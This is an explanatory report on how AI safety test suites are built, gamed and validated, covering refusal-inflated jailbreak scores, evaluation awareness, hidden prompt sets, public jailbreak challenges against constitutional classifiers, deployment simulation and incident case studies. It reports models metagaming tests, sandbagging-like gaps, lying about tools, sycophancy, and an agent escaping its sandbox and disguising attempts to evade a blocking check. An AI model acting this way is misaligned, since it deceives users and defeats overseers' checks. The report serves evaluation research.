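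Refusing more often is an easy way to improve a jailbreak score. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. In a later experiment, the researchers also had to check that answers were coherent, because a judge rates nonsense as harmless.

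A fix can also damage abilities that the suite doesn't measure, or measures only roughly. With the reported methods, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed a check that Chen and colleagues say can rule out only a collapse in ability. A fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance alone, although the drops aren't fully independent because some of the cases share an untrained model.

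In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score on audits of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These failures may be easy to fix, or the audit may measure only part of what the full training achieves. The agent also optimised the audit score directly, which could have inflated the 65%. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

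### Raising recall with near-copies

People who build a suite can also tune it to old findings. Suppose a suite flags 60 of 100 past findings. Its builders add reworded versions of the testers' inputs for the other 40, which raises recall to 100%. The testers then run another campaign on the same model and record 100 new findings of similar kinds. The original tests flag 60 of these, and the added tests flag 10 more that are close enough to the old inputs. Recall on the new findings is 70%, so the additions improved it by 10 percentage points, much less than the 40-point gain reported on the old findings.

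Near-copies also distort failure rates. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 tests, its failure rate is 5%. If the builders add 1,000 rewordings of tests that the model passes, and it passes those too, its failure rate drops to 2.5% without any change to the model.

Chen and colleagues used two rules that limit this kind of inflation. They required each benchmark to have at least 25 separate test cases, and they counted all the prompts a template generated from one scenario as a single case. They also required benchmarks for the same failure to differ from one another in subject, source, grading method or form of interaction.

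The way they combined the benchmarks helps as well. If a method closes shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is their geometric mean:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has a geometric mean of zero but an ordinary average of 60%. Adding more benchmarks like the first two would raise the average but leave the geometric mean at zero. A developer could also use the geometric mean to combine recall on different failure classes, but a broken grader in one class could then reduce the whole score to zero.

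### When the model recognises the test

A suite can become less reliable even if developers never tune a model to it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or supervise its work instead of staying within the task. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities.

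In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published an OpenAI study of how models respond to warnings. They compared six models' test results with similar real situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

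The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Hsu and Arnesen concluded that how a model interpreted the test's purpose mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% where they inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. The confusion is understandable because a warning in the middle of a task can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, which a model should ignore.

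The test remained useful for comparing models, as OpenAI reports, but the gaps between test and real-use results varied enough that it could rank some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose one model succeeds in 50% of test cases and does 10.2 points better in real use, reaching 60.2%, while another succeeds in 40% and does 37.4 points better, reaching 77.4%. The first looks safer in the test, but the second is safer in real use. With only six models, a rank correlation also has to exceed about 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real situations only approximately.

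Other evidence fits the more familiar pattern, in which models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. For three open-weight models, episodes were less often unsafe when the reasoning mentioned a possible test. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with such a mention were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without. If this held more widely, tests in simulation would underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use. However, the paper finds no systematic influence on outcomes, and the difference could arise because an obvious hazard makes a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing, but decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and carried out the hazardous task.

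*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work, with similarly mixed results. In some experiments, changing how strongly a model believed it was being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Other experiments found little effect. One study found that training a model on information about evaluations may make it behave more safely in tests even if it never mentions evaluations, so counting those mentions may miss part of the problem.

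A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. Making tests more realistic helps, but even a test built from real conversations can contain clues that it is a test if a program simulates the tool responses. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise audit scores directly, but rejected any method that made the model more likely to identify the audit as a test. Otherwise the agents could have raised the score by improving the model's test detection instead of its safety.

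### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

Many testers keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons that tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set and use it to find problems, while MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to assign grades. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set to check for overfitting, where a model does worse on new prompts than on familiar ones.

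If a model does much better on the practice set than on the official set, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report no measured gap because they leave out results for individual systems, which MLCommons may update online. The sets are large enough to reveal small gaps. If a model's true failure rate is 1% on both sets, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.25 percentage points overall, or 0.9 points within a single category.

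Finding no gap between scores on the two sets would be only mildly reassuring. Both sets come from the same suppliers and cover the same hazards and kinds of user, so tuning to the practice prompts could improve scores on both. The comparison can't reveal a category of harm that is missing from both sets, and neither can a random split of the findings.

Fixed prompts also cannot adapt to the model's answers. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model to get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study connected with the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval found that a few rounds of automatic adjustment could raise prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78%. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that defences that scored well on fixed sets of attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted.

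### What the remedies cost

MLCommons keeps its benchmark's official prompts and the details of its grader secret. Developers who had the grader could build it into their products to block any answer it would mark as unsafe, and so get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from fully examining the grader, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error in the scores. The resulting uncertainty can span several grades.

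A hidden set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because picking the version with the best score partly rewards luck. Limiting the number of submissions reduces the problem, as does reserving one test for the final check. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they based their final assessment on Petri audits, which had played no part in the choice. Both solutions give developers less feedback, so they may learn of a problem only when the model is nearly finished.

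Fresh prompts help reduce overfitting, but people have to write and check them. They can base some on recent failures. OpenAI did this after limited internal use of a long-running model revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. New prompts also make scores harder to compare over time, as Google found when it updated its prompts.

Running an older model on both sets of prompts can help show whether they are equally hard. Suppose a new model fails on 1% of the old prompts and 3% of the new ones. If a model trained before either set existed fails on 6% of both, the sets are probably about equally hard, and the new model's developer has probably overfitted it to the old prompts. This works only if the developer keeps the older model available.

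When separate teams build and validate a suite, near-copies are less rewarding because the builders can't see the findings that the validators will use. Separation also makes cheating harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a separate program scored the trained models, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden data. But separate teams may still have the same blind spots. In that experiment, the agents and the monitors that reviewed their code all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and another Claude model carried out and judged the audits. Separation can also slow repairs, because developers have to guess what went wrong unless the validators reveal the prompts that failed, and those prompts are then no longer secret.

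Rules for using a benchmark can discourage tuning that no hidden set would detect. MLCommons discourages methods that raise scores without a matching gain in safety, such as training a system to refuse whole topics because they're on the list of hazards. Developers also can't advertise a score for a system after changing its weights, instructions or safety features. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if its developer breaks the rules, even by accident. It relies partly on developers' own declarations to check compliance.

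Developers also need to decide when a test is no longer informative. MLCommons requires them to label results from superseded versions as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 90%, because that left too little room for improvement, or below 5%, because the model might have lacked an ability the test required. A developer can keep an old test to check for regressions without counting it as evidence of progress, but the cost of running old tests then grows with each release.

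## Freezing the test first and checking it against later failures

In a prospective test, the developer freezes the suite before the findings exist, then scores it on whatever people find afterwards. The builders therefore can't have tuned it to those findings, even by accident. In a held-out test, by contrast, somebody already has the findings that the developer hides.

The developer also freezes the taxonomy, which matters most for novel failure classes. Analysts who sort a finished log usually give everything in it a class, including the findings they later hold out. In a prospective test, the developer can count how many new findings fit none of the existing classes. The count leaves out anything the new search misses, so it applies only to those searchers, that model and that period.

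### A protocol and a worked example

The developer first fixes everything it could later adjust to improve the result: the tests, the graders, the number of runs, and the taxonomy and its sorting rules. It also states what will count as flagging a finding and when the search will end, then files a dated copy with an outside registry.

A new team then attacks the model without having seen the suite or the old log. Its instructions should be broad, such as "report anything the product shouldn't do." If the team earns money only for reaching forbidden goals on a list, it has little reason to report other failures.

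At least two judges sort the findings without knowing which the suite flagged. They put each finding in a frozen class or mark it as fitting none, then group the unmatched findings into new classes. The developer can mix in some old findings to measure how often the judges mistake a known class for a new one.

Suppose a developer does this with the suite for the 30 failure classes in the earlier example, and the fresh team records 60 findings on the next model. The judges place 51 of them in known classes. The other nine form three new classes of five, three and one.

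| | Findings | Flagged by the frozen suite | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 51 | 46 | 90% |
| Three new classes | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| All findings | 60 | 48 | 80% |

The result also tests the Good–Turing estimate from the old log, which put the missing mass at 3%. If that figure held for the new team and model, about two of the 60 findings would fall outside the taxonomy. The probability of nine or more would be less than 1 in 10,000, assuming the findings are independent. Either the new team searches differently or the new model fails differently. The developer can find out which by trying the nine findings on the old model. Any that work there are failures the first team could have found but missed.

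The judges should not know the suite's results. If they learn that the suite missed seven of the nine unusual findings, they might file those seven under broad existing headings. Recall would then be 2/2, or 100%, on new classes and 46/58, or 79%, on known classes. Overall recall would still be 80%, but the evidence that the suite misses new classes would be gone.

Even if all 60 findings had fitted the taxonomy, new classes could still make up to about 5% of what this team would find, by the 3/N rule for samples with no exceptions.

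### A public challenge to a frozen safeguard

In February 2025, Anthropic published an automated safety score for a system of two classifiers that screened a language model's inputs and outputs, and then invited the public to break the system. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). It mainly wanted them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field.

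Over two months, 183 active participants had already spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons.

The evidence for the new version came from automated tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. Sharma and colleagues made part of this a demanding held-out test, with 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and they had designed others specifically to beat classifiers. No single technique got answers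 to all ten questions in the automated test, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their test jailbreaks as possible within a limit on false alarms. The score therefore partly reflects tuning to those jailbreaks, which is a weakness in a held-out test.

From 3 to 10 February, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

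The automated score and the outcome of the challenge are compatible because they measure different things. The 4.4% is the share of prompts in a fixed set that worked. If an attack had an independent 4.4% chance on each of eight questions, it would get answers to all eight about once in 70 billion tries. But real successes are far from independent, since a strategy that gets past a classifier on one question often works on the next, and a person can build on a partial success.

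The challenge is weaker evidence about novel failure classes. Anthropic had chosen the eight questions, so the harm was already in its taxonomy, and participants had already tried most of the broad types of successful strategy on the prototype. On the scale of four degrees of novelty, these strategies are at most new techniques for a known harm. Even so, participants broke the frozen system within a week, using attacks that its automated test results had suggested it would resist.

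An automated grader told participants in the challenge whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. In real use, Anthropic could also watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the system. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the later success may partly reflect stronger incentives.

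### What the contest counted as a failure

The contest had one, two or four successes, depending on the scoring rule, though the difference would not matter to someone seeking the information. By Anthropic's criteria, one of the four winners had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, because it required feeding in parts of one answer. HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

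On his weblog, Willison (2025) criticised the earlier contest for focusing on a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The prototype's results support this criticism. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model's answers, no report had acceptable answers to more than five.

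One report on the prototype did appear to be a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error outside the classifiers, which let participants receive a short stretch of text after a classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it as a classifier failure. That was right for their question, but under the protocol above it would have been one of the most valuable findings. A suite that tested only the classifiers' decisions could not have caught the error, and judges with no class for faults in the surrounding software would have had to create one.

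The graders made mistakes too. In the public challenge, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Participants usually resubmitted, but a developer counting rare findings needs people to recheck the refusals. In the prototype contest, the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring instead of defeating the classifiers.

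### Later versions and fresh campaigns

After the challenge, further attacks revealed two broad weaknesses in classifiers of this type. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared some of the designs on about 7,000 exchanges from past campaigns, all with human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They also used these exchanges to choose how much weight to give each part of a combined classifier, so they needed new attacks for an independent check.

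The researchers had human red-teamers try to get four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Attacks answering all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
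| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version has the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. That ranking is uncertain because the counts are so small. A campaign of 198,000 queries would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time at the two-stage version's rate, and about 12% of the time at the first system's rate. The comparison is weaker still because queries from the same attacker are related, the campaigns targeted different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some campaigns.

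The two-stage version shows how much a finding of no universal jailbreaks depends on who searches. The bounty participants found no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have missed them. For the final version, the participants spent about 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but that result may also depend on who searched.

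Anthropic has since used public searches for other risks. It opened a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities when it brought back its Fable model in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a security researcher's post on the blog El lado del mal.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

A human campaign can reveal a serious weakness, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter one. OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses that question with a forecast that the company can check after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

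1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its taxonomy, freezes a grader for each category, and uses the rates in the simulated answers as its forecast.
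5. After release, the same graders run on real conversations. OpenAI checks whether a new kind of failure has appeared, whether each known kind became more or less common as forecast, and how close the predicted rates were.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and the other 9 mostly covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool.

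OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other, called Challenging Prompts, used prompts from real conversations that had previously made a model misbehave, and was available for nine of the harmful-content categories. OpenAI says it uses this set of prompts for system cards and launch decisions. The set closely resembles a suite built from old findings, but the study tested how well it predicted failure rates and did not measure its recall.

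For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance: the simulation would beat the previous-rate forecast, it would beat Challenging Prompts, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT answers.

### How the forecasts scored

If K of N real answers show some misbehaviour and the forecast rate was p, the score for that category is:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

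A lower loss means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. The researchers averaged the difference in loss between two forecasting methods over all categories. They then calculated a p-value, which is how often the simulation would have an average advantage at least this large if each category's difference were equally likely to favour either method. A small p-value means luck is an unlikely explanation for the simulation's advantage.

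The timing complicates the result. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the real outcomes. After seeing them, they corrected two errors. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it should, and the other had done the same to the previous-rate forecast.

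| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. In the final analysis, the first hypothesis had no support. The second passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers caution against calling this result confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing every version, but they work for OpenAI, the data are private, and outsiders cannot rerun the main study.

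Two categories show why the simulation didn't beat the assumption of no change overall. The rate at which models lied about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers, and the simulation predicted 198. For invented facts, the simulation predicted 127 when the real rate was 322, and the previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. The simulation's advantage in the first category and its disadvantage in the second almost cancelled out. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones.

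### Old failures as a guide to new rates

The comparison most relevant to recall on past findings is how often each method predicted the direction of change. In the same 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents these as results for GPT-5.4, but they combine three releases, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

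Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because its extremism prompts produced no failures in any of the models and so it predicted no change each time. The real rate rose, fell and rose again, including an 18-fold increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Without the three ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

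The evidence therefore favours the simulation, but the gap is less certain than 92% against 54% suggests. The ties are still informative, because old prompts that no longer cause any failures cannot show that a failure is becoming more common. In other cases, failures became more common on the hardest old prompts but less common in ordinary use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

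The simulation's predicted rates were usually close. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to predicting either 15 or about 7 failures per 100,000 when the real rate is 10. But a developer preparing for a release also has to worry about the largest errors, and one GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

That error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product. The researchers isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating the answers, which they have since changed. Real rates also changed after release. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than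 from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods. The choice of weeks can therefore affect how accurate a forecast looks.

### Calculator hacking and the search for new classes

The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0, too low by a factor of about three.

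Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release afterwards, the automated audit flagged the behaviour, so they conclude that the method would have revealed it before users encountered it. This matters because the audit didn't depend on anyone having written a test for calculator hacking. It found the failure by having the new model answer conversations that had gone well with the old one.

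But the researchers already knew what the audit should find, and the behaviour was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. They rightly call the result limited evidence. At 95% confidence, one success in one try is consistent with an audit that catches only 5% of new behaviours.

Calculator hacking may not have been a new class. The taxonomy has a category for lying about tools, which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results, and a judge could reasonably have put calculator hacking there. In that case, the study would have found no new classes.

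GPT-5.4 was the better opportunity for a prospective test, but the audit of its real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. This is consistent with the third hypothesis, provided that the audit recognises any new kind that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

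If it took 50 examples to recognise a new behaviour in the audit, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. Even a rate of 0.00286% would produce about 2,900 cases a day on a service that gives 100 million answers daily. The GPT-5.4 study could not show whether the simulation would have found a new class in advance, because none appeared.

### Realistic tests and public conversations

Old conversations help reduce evaluation awareness. The researchers gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional evaluations. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests involved schoolwork or users informally testing the model.

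Metagaming followed a similar pattern, occurring in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.84% to 76% of cases in the traditional evaluations. On all three measures in the study, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This makes it less likely that a model behaves well in the simulation only because it has recognised a test.

Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The researchers had each of three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 of them. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

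An independent auditor could therefore get rough estimates without access to OpenAI's logs. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models especially well because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

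### Rare failures and abilities that old users never had

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other tests, and does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also generates only one new answer per conversation, so it can miss failures that build up over many exchanges. OpenAI suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the heavier sampling afterwards, which could help with rare failures in familiar uses.

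New abilities are harder to cover, and the researchers caution that their results don't show the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. They have tried extending it to agents that edit files and run programs. Using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave the imitator extra material, such as the original records and code, a second model trying to identify the real record picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The extra material makes the simulated tools much more realistic, but the tasks still come from people who were using an older model.

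Suppose a new model can make phone calls, and after release 2% of conversations use this ability. If the model misbehaves in 1% of those, the failure occurs in 0.02% of all conversations, about seven times the detection threshold in the GPT-5.4 study. An audit of 700,000 real conversations would contain about 140 examples. The simulation before release might contain none, because users didn't ask the old model to make calls. A developer can sometimes learn of such failures from a small internal release, as in the case that OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. To find them before even that release, someone has to test the new ability deliberately.

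## Cases in which existing tests missed a new kind of failure

Developers have published detailed accounts of several failures that their own tests missed. In some cases, the failure class was known but nobody had written a test for it. In others, a new ability made the failure possible.

### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT users shared screenshots of the answers. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring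 an earlier version on Monday.

Before an update like this, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality. It also ran safety tests, had expert testers talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

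None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the problem was well known. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trial was misleading because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The update had also introduced thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. The model had learned partly from the same kind of feedback that OpenAI then used to judge it, so Goodhart's law could apply even though the trial involved real people and no fixed prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It suspects that several changes, each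 of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the sycophancy. It was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but a few said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these comments against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

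The choice looks easier in hindsight than it was. If testers felt uneasy about one update in four, and one in 20 had a serious problem, only a fifth of their warnings would be correct, even if they were uneasy about every bad update. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this case how much weight their impressions deserve.

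OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

OpenAI also observed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A flattering answer does more damage when someone wants personal advice than when they want code. New uses can therefore make old findings less representative even when the model has gained no new ability.

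### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. Employees were using it under monitoring, with limited access, when it took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, an evaluation required the model to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-breaking entries.

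On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt so that the check wouldn't catch it. It told the user what it was doing.

Tests designed for models that work for short periods could easily miss both problems. In the first example, a test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no escape. The actual evaluation ran long enough, but it measured training steps, on which the model did very well. In the second example, a test that judged one action at a time might have passed several actions that together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

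OpenAI calls the failures novel, whereas thezvi finds none of them really unexpected. He considers breaking restrictions to finish a task the most classic alignment failure. Both descriptions are reasonable. The class was old if it is defined as broadly as "exceeds its permissions". But earlier models had given up on the public submission without finding a way out, so their logs could not have contained a successful escape. The escape is a failure that a new capability made possible, which is one of the four degrees of novelty on the scale.

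OpenAI paused access to the model, built adversarial tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users more ways to inspect and control the work. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be valuable evidence that such tests reflect real-world behaviour, but the company gives no figures and made several other changes at about the same time. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to failures like the ones that inspired the tests.

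OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out.

This replay is close to a measurement of recall on past findings. OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the failures were not held out. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its original action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructions are imperfect. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay can't show whether the monitor would have caught it behaving badly. The number of situations is also small. If the model had attempted ten serious actions and the safeguards had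 caught all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the report, but objects that it doesn't explain why the old system caught the problem only after the event, or how the new one will catch behaviour nobody has anticipated. OpenAI partly accepts the second point, since it says that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour and that developers therefore need limited releases, monitoring and a way to pause.

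Later results from GPT-6 Astra are a reason for caution about tests built from a single incident. Astra got a perfect score in the test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios differ, but the perfect score in one did not carry over to the other.

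### Break-ins in old test records

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 past runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

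All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access on.

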